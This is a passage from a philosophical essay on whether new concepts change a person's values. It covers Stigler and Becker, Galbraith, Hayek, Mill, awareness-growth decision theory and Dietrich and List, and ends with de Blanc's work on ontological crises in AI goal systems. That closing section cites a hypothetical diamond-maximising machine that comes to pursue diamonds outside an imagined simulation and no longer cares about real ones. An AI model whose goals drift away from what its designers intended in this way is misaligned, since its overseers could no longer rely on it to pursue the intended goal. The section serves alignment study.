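Z stands for everything else the listener enjoys. Skill grows with past listening and with education, but the utility function U never changes.

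To see how this works, suppose that appreciation is simply skill multiplied by hours, and that the listener could otherwise earn £10 an hour. A beginner with a skill of 1 gets one unit of appreciation from an hour's listening, so a unit costs £10 in lost earnings. With a skill of 2, an hour yields two units and each costs £5. The practised listener consumes more music appreciation because it has become cheaper, much as people eat more strawberries in June. (The beginner's true cost is somewhat below £10, because listening now also builds skill that will save time later. Stigler and Becker subtract this saving, which shrinks as the listener gets older and has fewer years left to benefit.)

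The theory implies that exposure can lead people to spend less time on music, which one wouldn't have guessed from "people come to like music". Suppose our listener began with two hours a week. If they want six units of appreciation now that each unit takes less time, they will listen for three hours. If they want only three units, they will listen for an hour and a half, and still get more out of music than before. So exposure increases listening time only if demand for appreciation responds strongly to the time each unit takes.

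Heroin works the other way round in this theory. Past use makes euphoria harder to produce, so each unit of it takes more heroin. A user whose demand for euphoria falls only a little as it becomes harder to produce will take more and more heroin while getting less and less euphoria. Stigler and Becker infer that a tax will reduce consumption of something like music more than it reduces an addict's use of a harmful drug. Economists could test this prediction whatever they think about tastes.

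Someone who has never heard music and has no concept of it poses a difficulty, because their utility function already includes M. By the dependence claim, they can't want music appreciation *as* music appreciation. M must therefore represent a readiness to enjoy music if they ever hear it, which isn't yet a want. Or perhaps they have always wanted something broader, such as pleasure, and music is one more way to get it. On the first reading, their tastes in Stigler and Becker's sense can stay constant while their values, meaning what they want and rank outcomes by, change a great deal. Stigler and Becker's view would then be compatible with the change claim. Only the second reading conflicts with it, and accepting that reading requires a reason to think that the music lover cares about pleasure in general and not about music. Stigler and Becker don't offer one. Near the end, they say they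 would welcome explanations of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

Their treatment of knowledge is more convincing. Someone who learns that certain berries contain vitamin C may start eating them to prevent scurvy, but like the preference for fluoride toothpaste, this is not a new value.

The same argument covers advertising. An advertisement can convince a buyer that a ring will bring two units of social distinction rather than one. If the ring costs £100, the buyer now expects to pay £50 a unit instead of £100, and need not want distinction any more than before. Stigler and Becker add that the extra distinction may exist only in the buyer's mind. The theory can therefore fit any case in which an advertisement makes a product more attractive, because one can always describe the effect as a belief about how much of some old good the product delivers.

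### Galbraith's demons

Stigler and Becker were arguing against John Kenneth Galbraith. In *The Affluent Society*, Galbraith (1958) gave the name "dependence effect" to the way producing goods creates the wants that the goods then satisfy. This happens through advertising and also through emulation, since one man's consumption becomes his neighbour's wish, as he put it in the chapter reprinted in *Consumer Behavior and the Dependence Effect*.

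In *The Dependence Effect*, Galbraith imagines a man assailed each morning by demons that fill him with a passion for silk shirts on some days and for kitchenware, chamber pots or orange squash on others. If this simply happened to him, we should applaud anyone who found him the goods. But if he had cultivated the demons himself, and every attempt to satisfy them stirred them to greater efforts, he might wonder whether he needed more goods or fewer demons. Galbraith concluded that a person's wants can be urgent only if they are "original with himself" (quoted by Econlib), and that we can't justify producing goods by pointing to wants that their production creates.

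In his 1961 reply, *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, Friedrich Hayek calls Galbraith's premise "perfectly true" but says that the conclusion doesn't follow. He thinks our innate wants are probably confined to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn to want everything else by seeing other people enjoy it. He would never have felt a need for Jane Austen's novels if she hadn't written them. If that made the need unimportant, the same would go for music, painting and the rest of human culture. He adds that schools deliberately instil a taste for literature, and even employ producers of literature to do it.

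Hayek is surely right that where a want came from doesn't settle how much it matters. Galbraith's example is persuasive because the demons are a nuisance, and an education in poetry usually isn't one. Hayek concedes that Galbraith would have had a point if producers could decide what people will want, but he thinks they can't. Each producer tries to, but so do all the others, and their combined efforts are only one part of the surroundings that shape a person's tastes.

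Galbraith and Hayek both thought that people have many wants they would not have had in a different society. Neither was asking whether these wants serve an older one, so their agreement supports created wants less than it first appears to. Hayek writes that a modern person tends "to find out what he wants" by looking at what the neighbours do and at displays of goods, which suggests that the want was already there. Steve Jobs similarly told *Business Week* in 1998 that "people don't know what they want until you show it to them", a remark that the Independent Institute's *Steve Jobs and John Kenneth Galbraith on the Dependence Effect* sets beside Galbraith's argument. Galbraith would take the remark to mean that showing people a product creates the want, while Lancaster would take it to mean that showing them the product only introduces them to something that suits the wants they already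 have.

Elsewhere Hayek goes further, saying that we want most of the things civilisation teaches us about because they produce feelings we would not otherwise have known. If so, a reader of Jane Austen is like the traveller who enjoys floating, not the one who takes the train. But Hayek doesn't argue for this claim, and Stigler and Becker could answer that the reader has only become more skilled at producing a familiar kind of enjoyment.

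### From means to end

A person can also start out wanting something as a means and come to want it for its own sake. John Stuart Mill describes this in chapter 4 of *Utilitarianism* (1861). He says money is originally no more desirable than a heap of glittering pebbles, and is worth only what it will buy. Yet some people come to want to have money more than they want to spend it, and this desire can keep growing while their desires for the things money buys weaken. He thinks something similar happens with power and fame, and with virtue, the case he most wanted to explain.

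The miser is a much better example of a created want than the traveller on the train. No one could have wanted money before money existed, and the miser still wants it after losing the wants he used to satisfy with it.

But Mill himself thought happiness is the only thing people desire as an end. He says money has become part of what the miser means by happiness, so there is still one constant desire, with different ingredients. We can describe the miser this way, but we learn little about him from it, because a spendthrift also wants to be happy.

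*Virtue Non Est Disputandum?* (Dabbs 2021) extends Stigler and Becker's approach to virtue, Mill's favourite case, by modelling it as a form of human capital, a means to other ends rather than a taste. Virtue is often useful, but people can give up a tool when it stops being useful, and Mill's point was that some people would not give up virtue even then.

Kaj Sotala, who writes on psychology and artificial intelligence, has suggested a way that means might turn into ends, in which concepts play a part. He starts from reinforcement learning, the mathematical theory of how an agent learns which actions bring rewards. In this theory, the reward of a state is what the agent gets immediately from being there, while its value also includes what the agent can expect to get by moving on from it. If a state brings no reward but leads in one step to a state with a reward of 5, its value is about 5.

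Sotala proposes that agents form concepts by grouping situations that are alike in what the agent can do. For example, if a pile of money is fifty steps away, you can walk over and pick it up whichever direction it is in, so it is useful to have the concept "within reach". If the money is on the Moon or orbiting Alpha Centauri, you can't get it, and "out of reach" will do for both cases. Sotala suggests that people then come to value some of these concepts for their own sake, because the situations they cover have been rewarding in the past. A child whose parents praise her for sharing her toys, for instance, will eventually share them without the praise.

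Sotala proposes that an agent forms a concept because it helps the agent get something it already wants, and only later comes to want what the concept describes. He allows that curiosity also produces concepts, so not all of them begin this way. If he is right about the child, she has a new value that grew out of an older wish for approval, and she could not have had it without the concept of sharing.

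He has since become less sure. He now suspects that people may never quite take on new final values, and that they have only a few basic desires, such as to feel loved, safe and competent. Everything else they want would then be a strategy for satisfying those desires, which the right change of belief could undo. His example is an athlete who feels that sport is part of who they are, but who becomes disabled and in time builds a different life. The example is fair, but it doesn't seem to show that the athlete valued sport only as a means. People also recover from the deaths of friends, and we don't usually conclude that they valued those friends only as a means.

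### Who owns the air

Sotala also discusses a case in which a whole society had to revise a concept. American law traditionally gave a landowner everything above the land, "to an indefinite extent, upwards". Nobody needed to set a limit while people made little use of the air, but once aeroplanes arrived, it mattered whether an airline needed permission from everyone whose land it crossed. Congress declared the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1946, noting that otherwise every transcontinental flight would expose the operator to countless trespass suits.

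Sotala reads this as people using their existing values to decide what their concept of ownership should now cover. They wanted air travel, and an aeroplane that flies high enough does the landowner no harm. The facts of the 1946 case support him. A North Carolina farmer named Causby kept chickens near an airfield, and military aircraft flew over so low that the terrified birds flew into the walls and died. The court rejected the idea that he owned the sky but held that the government had taken something from him. Both halves of the ruling rest on interests that people already had in 1900, in getting about and in being able to use their own land.

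The case of a landowner who prized being master of everything above his fields is less clear. Before the aeroplane, he had no reason to ask whether he cared about the air at ten thousand feet or only about being left alone. His existing values may not have contained an answer, in which case any answer he settled on was partly new.

### Ammann's argument from open-endedness

Ammann (2023), in *Premise one*, has names for several ways in which values might change:

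- In *replacement*, a new value takes over from an old one on the same issue. Anna eats meat, changes her view of the moral standing of animals, and becomes a vegetarian.
- In *development*, someone adds a value without giving any up. Bob goes on valuing courage and comes to value compassion as well.
- In *refinement*, a value becomes more detailed. Clara used to think that honesty meant not saying false things, and now thinks that it also rules out deceiving people by other means.

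The landowner who works out what he thinks about the upper air has refined a value. The miser's values seem to develop at first, but by the end the change looks closer to replacement. The traveller who takes the train fits none of these categories.

Ammann counts a change as genuine only if it shows in how the person reasons and acts and could have gone differently. Clara, for instance, might have refined her idea of honesty by deciding what she thought about white lies. If a change was bound to happen, Ammann would call it the unfolding of a latent value the person already held.

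This second condition is useful, but it gives odd results both when a change is inevitable and when it isn't. Most children will develop romantic interests at puberty more or less whatever happens to them, yet it would be strange to say that a six-year-old already values romance. In Stigler and Becker's theory, a listener with different parents might have built up skill in jazz instead of opera, but their utility function would have been the same. So whether a change was inevitable doesn't prove whether the value is new or was there from the start.

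Ammann's main argument is that people have limited minds and don't start life with a complete picture of the world, so they are bound to meet situations they have never considered and have no attitude towards. When they form an attitude to such a situation, she says, their values must have changed. Anyone who denies this has to suppose that people already had representations of everything they would ever come to care about.

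But the traveller had no attitude to trains before considering them, and then formed one without changing how they weighed speed and safety. They also didn't need a representation of a train beforehand. Someone who knows how to add can add two numbers they have never seen without having stored the answer, and a standard can likewise apply to things its holder has never thought of. So for the argument to work, a new situation must also have some feature that the person's existing standards don't cover, such as weightlessness or perhaps the upper air. Such situations seem very likely to exist, given how little anyone starts with, but this is a weaker and more piecemeal conclusion than Ammann's.

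One of Ammann's examples shows how easily the two kinds of case can be confused. A child who hates violence of any sort might grow up to be a pacifist, or might come to believe that a state with a monopoly of force is the best way to keep the peace. Ammann takes this to show that the child's values were not yet determined. A defender of fixed tastes could accept the example, since both adults hate violence and may disagree only about what prevents it. To tell whether their values differ, one would have to ask the pacifist whether she would use force if she were certain that it would prevent worse violence. If she would still refuse, she now objects to using force for its own sake, not just because she wants a more peaceful world.

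### Whether anything could refute fixed tastes

Ammann considers the reply that only shallow values change, while the fundamental ones they serve stay fixed. On this view, Garry, who has taught himself to love poetry, may only have found a new source of pleasure.

She objects that one can always say this. If someone stops liking chocolate, we can say that it was only ever a means to tasty food, and if they stop liking food, that it was only ever a means to pleasure. An account that fits whatever happens "explains too much (and thereby nothing at all)". We also can't predict whether Garry will like jazz from knowing that he seeks pleasure.

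Suppose a woman prefers tea to music on Monday and music to tea on Friday. We can describe this apparent change in her preferences with a single utility function that depends on the day as well as the option. It gives tea 2 and music 1 on Monday, and tea 1 and music 2 on Friday, and the function itself stays the same all week. We can write such a function for any sequence of preferences, so the claim that everyone has *some* constant utility function is compatible with anything they might do.

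Stigler and Becker's theory comes closer to this than it may seem, because their listener's skill depends on past listening, so the past affects the calculation. The theory avoids being empty by restricting how the past can matter. Past experience has to work through skill or knowledge, which change what things cost the person, and the theory requires that people buy less of what costs more. Stigler and Becker admit that their thesis "does not permit of direct proof" and even call it trivial, since it amounts to recommending that economists use ordinary economic reasoning wherever they can. They want readers to judge it by how much it explains.

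They also make Ammann's complaint in reverse. They argue that saying tastes have changed is a "convenient crutch" for an analyst who has run out of ideas, since one can say it about any behaviour. This is reasonable, because saying that people acquired a taste for railways doesn't explain the railway boom either. Both views become empty if their defenders can add a hidden or new taste whenever they need one. Either view becomes testable once its defenders say beforehand which tastes people have and how they will act on them. In that form, the fixed-tastes view seems right about vitamin C and probably right about most train passengers, but I would be surprised if it were right about everything.

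### Telling a redirected want from a created one

One test is whether an observer could have predicted the want. The observer estimates what someone cares about from their choices among familiar things, describes the new thing in those terms, and predicts how much the person will want it. If the prediction is about right, there is no need to suppose a new value. If it is badly wrong, that is a reason to look further, because the person may have acquired a new value or the observer may have overlooked an old one.

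Another test is to offer a substitute. Some people spend their weekends on preserved steam railways. The engines are slow and passengers often get off where they got on, so no combination of speed and safety can explain the attraction. A defender of fixed tastes will suggest that these people want company, nostalgia, or something to repair. Those are good guesses, and we can test them by offering the same people a club for old buses, which provides all three. If they switch without regret, steam was a means to those things. If they still miss the steam engines, they seem to want steam engines for their own sake.

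One can also ask, as with the town's interest in other worlds, whether the new value would outlast the old one. In a similar test, psychologists train rats to press a lever for food, then make the food repellent by pairing it with sickness. Some rats then press less, but heavily trained rats may keep pressing. These rats don't seem to have come to value the lever, and their pressing is usually explained as habit. So persistence alone doesn't show that an agent values something. One should also look at whether the agent will do new and inconvenient things to get it. A miser passes this test because he keeps finding new ways to save.

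Even a want that passes all these tests may not have come from the concept. Almost everyone in Victorian Britain knew what a steam engine was, but most never grew fond of one. Those who did presumably needed the concept, but they also needed years of watching engines, and perhaps a relative who worked on the railway. The miser, too, knew about money long before he loved it. To find out how much the concept contributes by itself, we would have to compare people who have just acquired it with similar people who haven't, before either group has had much experience of the thing itself. Some field studies of exposure to new ideas attempt roughly this.

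## Ranking options one had never thought of

Someone who has never heard of spacecraft has no view on whether spacecraft are better than trains. Once they hear of spacecraft, they have to fit them somewhere into their ranking. To say whether the person's values are still the same, we need a rule for comparing the old, shorter ranking with the new, longer one. Decision theorists have come close to stating such a rule while working on another problem, how to revise one's beliefs on discovering a new possibility.

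Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, use the term "awareness growth" for coming to consider possibilities or distinctions one had not considered before, as opposed to learning which of the known possibilities is true. They describe a conservationist who plans to release a moth that may eat an invasive cactus. When she sees a moth land on a native plant, it occurs to her that the moth might become a pest itself. She already had the concepts of a moth and a pest but had never put them together. By contrast, they say, someone in the early 1900s could not even have entertained the idea that space is curved.

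Steele and Stefánsson model awareness growth in the same way whether someone gains a new concept or notices something they had overlooked, because either gap can distort a decision. But only gaining a new concept involves a change of ontology, and several of the theory's standard examples are oversights.

### Why ordinary learning is not enough

The usual theory of learning is Bayesian updating. Suppose the conservationist thinks a drought is as likely as not. She gives the moth a 0.6 chance of eating the cactus if there is a drought and a 0.9 chance if there isn't, which makes 0.75 overall. If she learns that a drought is coming, she should move to 0.6. In general, after learning A, her probability for B should be

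P(A and B) ÷ P(A)

In effect, she crosses out the possibilities that A rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add to 1. This may change her mind about releasing the moth, but she still wants to be rid of the cactus just as much. Economists who assume fixed tastes try to explain changes of preference this way wherever they can.

Crossing out possibilities can't add a new one, though. Her probabilities for the possibilities on her list already add to 1, leaving none for the moth becoming a pest. The formula doesn't help either, because it only works if what she learns already had a probability above zero. She hadn't assigned this possibility any probability, not even zero, because she had no opinion about it.

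She could already have set aside some probability for "none of the above". Discovering the pest problem would then only divide up that probability. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make sense of a proposition covering every possibility the agent can't describe. In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson argues that the case against such catch-alls fails, and defends a "refinement view" on which becoming more aware always means becoming better able to tell things apart.

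Even if de Canson is right about belief, a catch-all would need a utility as well as a probability. Karni and Vierø (2016) supply one with a model in which agents assign a value to outcomes they can't yet imagine and that may not exist. Such a value might represent a taste for surprises or a fear of the unknown, but we could infer little from it about how the agent will rank the particular outcome that turns up.

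### Adding possibilities and splitting them

Awareness can grow by expansion, in which the agent adds a possibility that excludes all the old ones, or by refinement, in which an old possibility splits into finer ones. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of a tenant deciding whether to keep renting a flat or buy one. At first the tenant considers only whether the landlord will raise the rent. Realising that the landlord might sell the flat is an expansion. Then realising that interest rates might go up is a refinement, because it splits each existing possibility into one where rates rise and one where they don't.

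*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2013) derives both kinds of growth from a list of actions the agent can take and a list of possible outcomes. In this model, a state of the world specifies the outcome each action would have. Suppose a doctor has two medicines, each of which will either cure the patient or do nothing. There are 2² = 4 states: both work, only the first works, only the second works, or neither does.

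If the doctor discovers that the medicines could also cause a rash, there are 3² = 9 states, the four old ones and five new ones. If the doctor instead discovers a third medicine, there are 2³ = 8 states. None of these is an old state, because each old state has split in two according to whether the third medicine works.

Karni and Vierø also consider discoveries that add nothing to either list. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and mosquitoes carrying yellow fever bred in the water. The doctors knew about both the bowls and the fever but did not suspect that the bowls contributed to the fever. In the model, they learned that something they had treated as impossible was possible. This changed their beliefs, but their ontology could have stayed the same.

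### Columbus's new continent

Another of Karni and Vierø's examples is Columbus, who set out to find a sea route to India. He presumably considered sinking, turning back and reaching India, but he could not have included a new continent among the outcomes. For simplicity, suppose that he gave reaching India a probability of 2/3 and turning back 1/3. He then became aware that there might be a continent in the way, and gave this a probability of 0.1.

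Under Karni and Vierø's rule, he should keep the ratios of the old probabilities. India was twice as likely as turning back, so he should divide the remaining 0.9 in the same proportion, giving 0.6 to India and 0.3 to turning back. They call this "reverse Bayesianism" because it is ordinary updating run backwards. If he later learned that there was no continent, he would remove the 0.1 and divide the other two probabilities by 0.9, which would bring them back to 2/3 and 1/3.

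The rule doesn't determine the probability of 0.1 for the continent. Karni and Vierø would infer this number from the choices he makes once he is aware of the continent. They say their theory is no worse off here than the ordinary Bayesian one, which doesn't determine people's starting probabilities either.

They derive the rule from axioms about preference, two of which link the agent's preferences before and after the discovery:

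- *Invariant risk preferences*: the agent ranks gambles over the old outcomes exactly as before.
- *Awareness consistency*: if two actions have the same results in all the new states, the agent ranks them as before, on the basis of the old states.

The first axiom implies that the new utility function extends the old one. With a suitable choice of scale, the new function assigns every old outcome the same number as before and also assigns a number to the new outcome.

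Suppose Columbus values reaching India at 10, a safe post at home at 7 and turning back at 0. Before he thinks of the continent, he gives the voyage a 2/3 chance of reaching India and a 1/3 chance of turning back. Its expected value is 2/3 × 10, about 6.7, so he stays at home. Suppose he then thinks of the continent and values it at 15. The voyage's expected value is now 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 15 = 7.5, so he sails. His ranking of the old outcomes hasn't changed, and he would still prefer the post at home to a gamble with the original odds. He now prefers the voyage because it also offers a 10% chance of reaching the continent.

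This is an exact sense in which someone can keep their old values while adding a new option. But Karni and Vierø assume that the old preferences survive and work out what follows, so their theorem is no evidence that people's preferences survive. The axioms also put no limits on the value of the continent. Columbus would have sailed for any value above 10, and we can learn that it is 15 only from his later choices. That value might reflect the gold he hopes to find there, which he already wanted, or a love of new continents that he acquired on hearing of one.

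### A surprise party and a singer in the shower

Steele and Stefánsson argue that keeping the old ratios is sometimes unreasonable. Suppose you see your partner go into your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair, which you think is nine times as likely as an innocent friendship. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for your birthday. Reverse Bayesianism requires you to keep that nine-to-one ratio, however much probability you give to the party. But the party would explain what you saw, so it is reasonable to become less confident of an affair relative to a friendship.

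The same can happen with refinement. You are going to a cinema that will show a French or German film, either a thriller or a comedy. It then occurs to you that the film's language might be easy or difficult. You know that the owner is simple-minded and would choose something easy, and you associate easy language with thrillers. You therefore become more confident that the film is a thriller, although you have only divided the old possibilities more finely.

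One could defend the rule by splitting the change into two steps, a discovery that leaves the ratios the same and a later update that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson reply that you learn nothing after the discovery that would explain the update. They allow that the rule may be sound in the restricted setting Karni and Vierø had in mind, where the possibilities are fully specified and exclude each other. More generally, they think the ratio between two old possibilities should stay the same if the discovery is irrelevant to comparing them and a further condition holds, though they admit this is true more or less by definition.

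*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) raises a different problem. You are staying in a flat that Bob, a tenant, shares with his landlord. You hear singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be either of them. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. It seems natural to lower the probabilities for Bob and the landlord equally, say to 0.4 each, leaving 0.2 for the other tenant.

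Suppose someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you think the tails side always has a lion on it. You then realise some of these coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead. You should still give heads 0.5, so any probability you give Stonehenge must come entirely from what you gave the lion. You might then give the lion 0.4 and Stonehenge 0.1.

In both cases, you begin with two equally likely possibilities and divide one of them in two, so the formal structure is the same. But the right response differs, so a rule based only on that structure will give the wrong answer in at least one case. Mahtani concludes that we also need to consider the agent's dispositions towards propositions they haven't yet thought of.

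Later writers have mostly either expected less of a general rule or sought a better account of what comes before it. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, proposes that we first describe how the agent's set of possibilities changes, then ask how their beliefs should extend to the new set. On this view, Mahtani's cases show that the first stage needs its own theory. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, examines whether the standard arguments for Bayesian updating also provide a rule for awareness growth. He finds that arguments that lead to the same conclusion about new evidence lead to different conclusions about awareness growth.

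These disputes are about belief, but values raise a parallel problem. A new possibility can be relevant to how likely two old ones are, and a new concept might be relevant to how good two old options are. If Constantin's soup errand and the quiet evening at home count as old outcomes, a person whose preference between them switches when they acquire the concept of generosity violates invariant risk preferences.

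### Inland or on the coast

A new ranking is a *conservative extension* of an old one if it covers more options and orders every pair of old options as before. This is one way to define "the same values" precisely. The philosopher Richard Bradley, whom Mahtani discusses at length, similarly says that when awareness grows by expansion, one should "conserve all prior relational beliefs and preferences".

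Refinement is harder. Suppose that someone choosing where to live values living inland at 6 and living on the coast at 4. They then learn that inland towns come in two kinds. Some are in frost hollows, where cold air collects on still nights, and others are on hillsides above the cold. They value a frost hollow at 2 and a hillside at 7. They can't choose which kind of town they will get, and think there is a 0.8 chance of a frost hollow. Living inland now scores

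0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 7 = 3.0

The coast still scores 4, so they now prefer it. Since the order of two old options has flipped, the new ranking isn't a conservative extension of the old one.

Bradley holds that finding one's categories too coarse gives one no reason to change one's degrees of belief in the coarse possibilities. If we applied this to values as well, living inland would have to keep its value of 6. That would be strange when the person expects to end up in a place they value at 2.

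The reversal does not settle whether any value has changed, because it depends on the person's beliefs as well as their values. Another person might value frost hollows, hillsides and the coast the same way but think that only half of the inland towns are in hollows. For them, living inland would score 4.5 and still beat the coast. Conservative extension therefore gives different results for two people who agree about how good each kind of place is.

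It also matters what the original 6 represented. Perhaps the person imagined sunny hillsides with the occasional cold spot. A region with a 0.2 chance of a frost hollow and a 0.8 chance of a hillside would score 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 7 = 6, the value they first gave to living inland. If they would still choose such a region over the coast, they still like what they had imagined. They have only learned that most of the interior isn't like that, and their change of mind is like that of the person who stops buying fluoride toothpaste.

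However, they had never heard of frost hollows, so they can't have had these proportions in mind. It would be better to ask what they thought back then about things they already had concepts of, such as dark mornings and frozen pipes. If they hated these, they are applying old dislikes to frost hollows. If they didn't mind them and simply began to dislike frost hollows on learning the term, there is a better case that a value has changed.

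Conservative extension can also hold when an agent has acquired a new value. The traveller who discovers they love floating still prefers trains to horses, and all their old rankings may be intact. The test can therefore show at most that the old preferences survived.

### What stays fixed when preferences change

Dietrich and List (2013), in *Where do preferences come from?*, look for something more stable than an agent's ranking of options. Like Lancaster, whom they cite, they think people prefer things for the properties those things have. Decision analysts already use this idea in multi-attribute utility theory, a standard method that describes each option by a list of its relevant properties, as the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains. In Dietrich and List's model, only some of an option's properties motivate the agent at a given time, and the set of motivating properties can change.

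They call the set of motivating properties M. The agent also has a *weighing relation*, which ranks bundles of properties. Of two options, the agent prefers the one whose bundle of properties in M ranks higher.

Their example is a choice between four cakes, each of which is either sweet or not and either healthy or not. The agent ranks the bundles in this order: sweet and healthy, healthy only, sweet only, neither. This one ranking produces a different set of preferences for each M.

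| Properties that motivate the agent | How the agent ranks the cakes |
|---|---|
| Sweetness and health | Sweet healthy, then unsweet healthy, then sweet unhealthy, then unsweet unhealthy |
| Sweetness only | The two sweet cakes tie, ahead of the two unsweet ones |
| Health only | The two healthy cakes tie, ahead of the two unhealthy ones |
| Neither | All four tie |

An agent who thinks only about sweetness prefers the sweet unhealthy cake to the unsweet healthy one. If health starts to motivate them as well, the preference reverses, but the weighing relation stays the same. Dietrich and List leave it to psychologists to say what makes a property motivating. It could be attention, emotion or understanding, or simply becoming aware of the property, which is how a new concept would affect preferences.

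Dietrich and List take seriously the worry that a model with so much freedom could explain anything. To make predictions, they need a hypothesis about which properties motivate people, in what circumstances, or how people weigh them. For instance, if at most three properties can motivate someone at once, that person can sort options into at most 2³ = 8 levels, since each option either has or lacks each property. Finding nine levels in an experiment would refute the hypothesis.

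They also prove that, provided the overlap of any two possible motivating sets is also a possible motivating set, a single weighing relation accounts for all of an agent's preferences exactly when the agent meets two conditions. First, the agent is indifferent between options with the same motivating properties. Second, when a further property becomes motivating, the agent's preference between two options that both lack it does not change.

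The second condition amounts to a limited form of conservative extension. If learning about other planets makes "other worlds" a motivating property, the town may change how it ranks a telescope against a road, because the telescope has that property. But it shouldn't change how it ranks a road against a swimming pool. If it did, and no other property had started or stopped motivating it, its values would have changed by either standard.

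### When the two standards disagree

We now have two tests for whether an agent's values have stayed the same. One is whether the agent keeps its old rankings, and the other is whether it keeps its underlying weighing of properties. An agent can pass either test and fail the other.

A man who gives no thought to his health prefers sweet cakes to healthy ones. He falls ill, starts to think about his health, and chooses healthy cakes instead. He has reversed an old ranking, so by the first standard his values have changed. But if he had always put health before sweetness whenever he thought about both, then by the second standard his values are the same and he is only thinking about his health more often.

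Another man has usually eaten sweet cakes without thinking of his health, but refused them whenever he remembered it. Today he remembers it and takes the sweet cake anyway. He ranks the cakes just as he did on days when he forgot about his health. But he used to put health before sweetness and now does the opposite, a change that only the second standard detects.

The second standard seems closer to what people usually mean by someone's values, at least in these cases. By that standard, the person choosing where to live may not have changed their values either, if their dislike of frost hollows comes from properties such as coldness that they already weighed. (Dietrich and List leave out uncertainty, so their model covers the comparison of particular places but not the 0.8 and 0.2.)

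The weighing relation is harder to apply to someone who has never had the relevant concept. Both men had thought about health before, so their earlier choices could show how they weighed it. The town's earlier choices show nothing about how it weighed "other worlds", just as the traveller's showed nothing about floating. Dietrich and List mention that the weighing relation could be read as only a set of dispositions, but then one could credit the town with a suitable disposition whatever it did. We could check whether the town's weighing stayed the same after it acquired the concept, but not whether the town already weighed things that way before.

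Someone who believes in fixed preferences might try to do without weighing relations by describing the options in finer detail and treating every change of preference as the result of ordinary learning. Dietrich and List object that the agent would then need to have given every relevant detail some probability in advance, and so could never have been unaware of any detail. Learning also normally rules possibilities out for good, so it can't easily explain why people switch back and forth between preferences. And it doesn't explain the recovering alcoholic who stays out of a bar because he predicts that, once inside, he would want the wine.

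Dietrich and List prefer another way to keep preferences fixed, which they call a "double ontology". It distinguishes the observer's set of options from the options as the agent perceives them. Someone who can't tell a café latte from a flat white sees one drink where the barista sees two, and is indifferent between them. They may come to prefer one after learning the difference. On this interpretation, they had a fixed ranking of perceived drinks all along, and learning the difference changed only which perceived drink each cup corresponded to.

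The mathematics and the agent's choices are the same on both interpretations. On the first, a new concept can change the agent's preferences, while on the second it changes the agent's ontology but not its fundamental preferences. Dietrich and List think we may ultimately need psychology to decide between the two interpretations. If the second is right, the identity claim is false of fundamental preferences, because an agent can change its ontology without changing them.

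Both interpretations assume that the old and new rankings have something in common, either the observer's options or the bundles of properties. But an agent that replaces its ontology instead of enlarging it may no longer be able to describe the options it used to rank.

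## Translating a goal into a new model of the world

Suppose a machine must keep a room at 20°C. It models the world with classical physics, in which temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so its goal is in effect about atoms. Then it switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are neither basic nor sharply defined and may not appear at all. The new model predicts the world better, but the machine's goal is still defined in the terms of the old one.

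*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) introduces the idea of an ontological crisis with roughly this case. An agent faces such a crisis when its goal is stated in terms that its new model of the world doesn't contain. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) credits de Blanc with the first definition of the problem.

Keeping the old ontology doesn't avoid the problem. *Ontology identification*, an article on the forum LessWrong, describes a machine that wants to make as much diamond as possible and can only believe in universes of classical atoms. When it sees evidence for quantum physics, the simplest explanation it can form is that a gigantic computer, built of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to its camera. So it tries to make diamonds in the universe outside the computer. Its goal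 and its ontology haven't changed, but it no longer cares about any diamond that we could hold.

### Scoring new states by old ones

De Blanc uses models with a finite number of hidden states, which the agent can't observe directly. At each step the agent takes an action x, and a matrix Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. The agent then gets a sensor reading, and a matrix A gives the probability of each reading in each state. The agent has the same sensors and possible actions in both models.

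Call the old model O₀ and the new one O₁. The agent has a utility function U for the states of O₀ but now thinks that O₁ is closer to the truth. De Blanc's solution is a map, φ, that gives each new state a set of probabilities over the old states. The utility of a new state s is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities:

(U∘φ)(s) = φ(1|s)·U(1) + φ(2|s)·U(2) + … + φ(n|s)·U(n)

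If φ matches a new state to an old state worth 10 with probability 0.7 and to one worth 0 with probability 0.3, the new state is worth 7.

It isn't obvious what these probabilities mean. The 0.7 is more like a degree of resemblance than a 70% chance that the world is in the first old state, because the agent no longer believes in the old states. Averaging is the standard way to value a gamble, but it is a less natural way to value something that resembles two other things. For example, a mule is about half horse and half donkey, but a farmer might prefer it to either, in which case its value to the farmer isn't an average of theirs.

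De Blanc lists three things that φ should do:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that relabelling the states makes no difference.
2. If the models have exactly the same structure, it should match their states one to one in a way that preserves that structure.
3. If they have nearly the same structure, it should come close to doing so.

An agent with two identical models has no reason to switch, so the second requirement matters mainly as a limiting case of the third. The third seems reasonable to him because both models describe the same reality and so should resemble each other.

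To find a map like this, de Blanc adds a second one running the other way, from old states to new. He calls it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse, and looks for the pair of maps that best lets each model simulate the other. To predict what an action does to a new state, the agent can translate the state into old terms with φ, apply the old model, and translate the result back with φ⁻¹. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the sensors will show. The best maps make this total as small as possible:

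Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, summed over the columns of the matrices. It measures how badly the second set of probabilities approximates the first, and is zero when they are the same. (The sensor terms here follow the paper's wording, because its printed formula multiplies matrices whose sizes don't fit.)

### Four squares that turn out to be five

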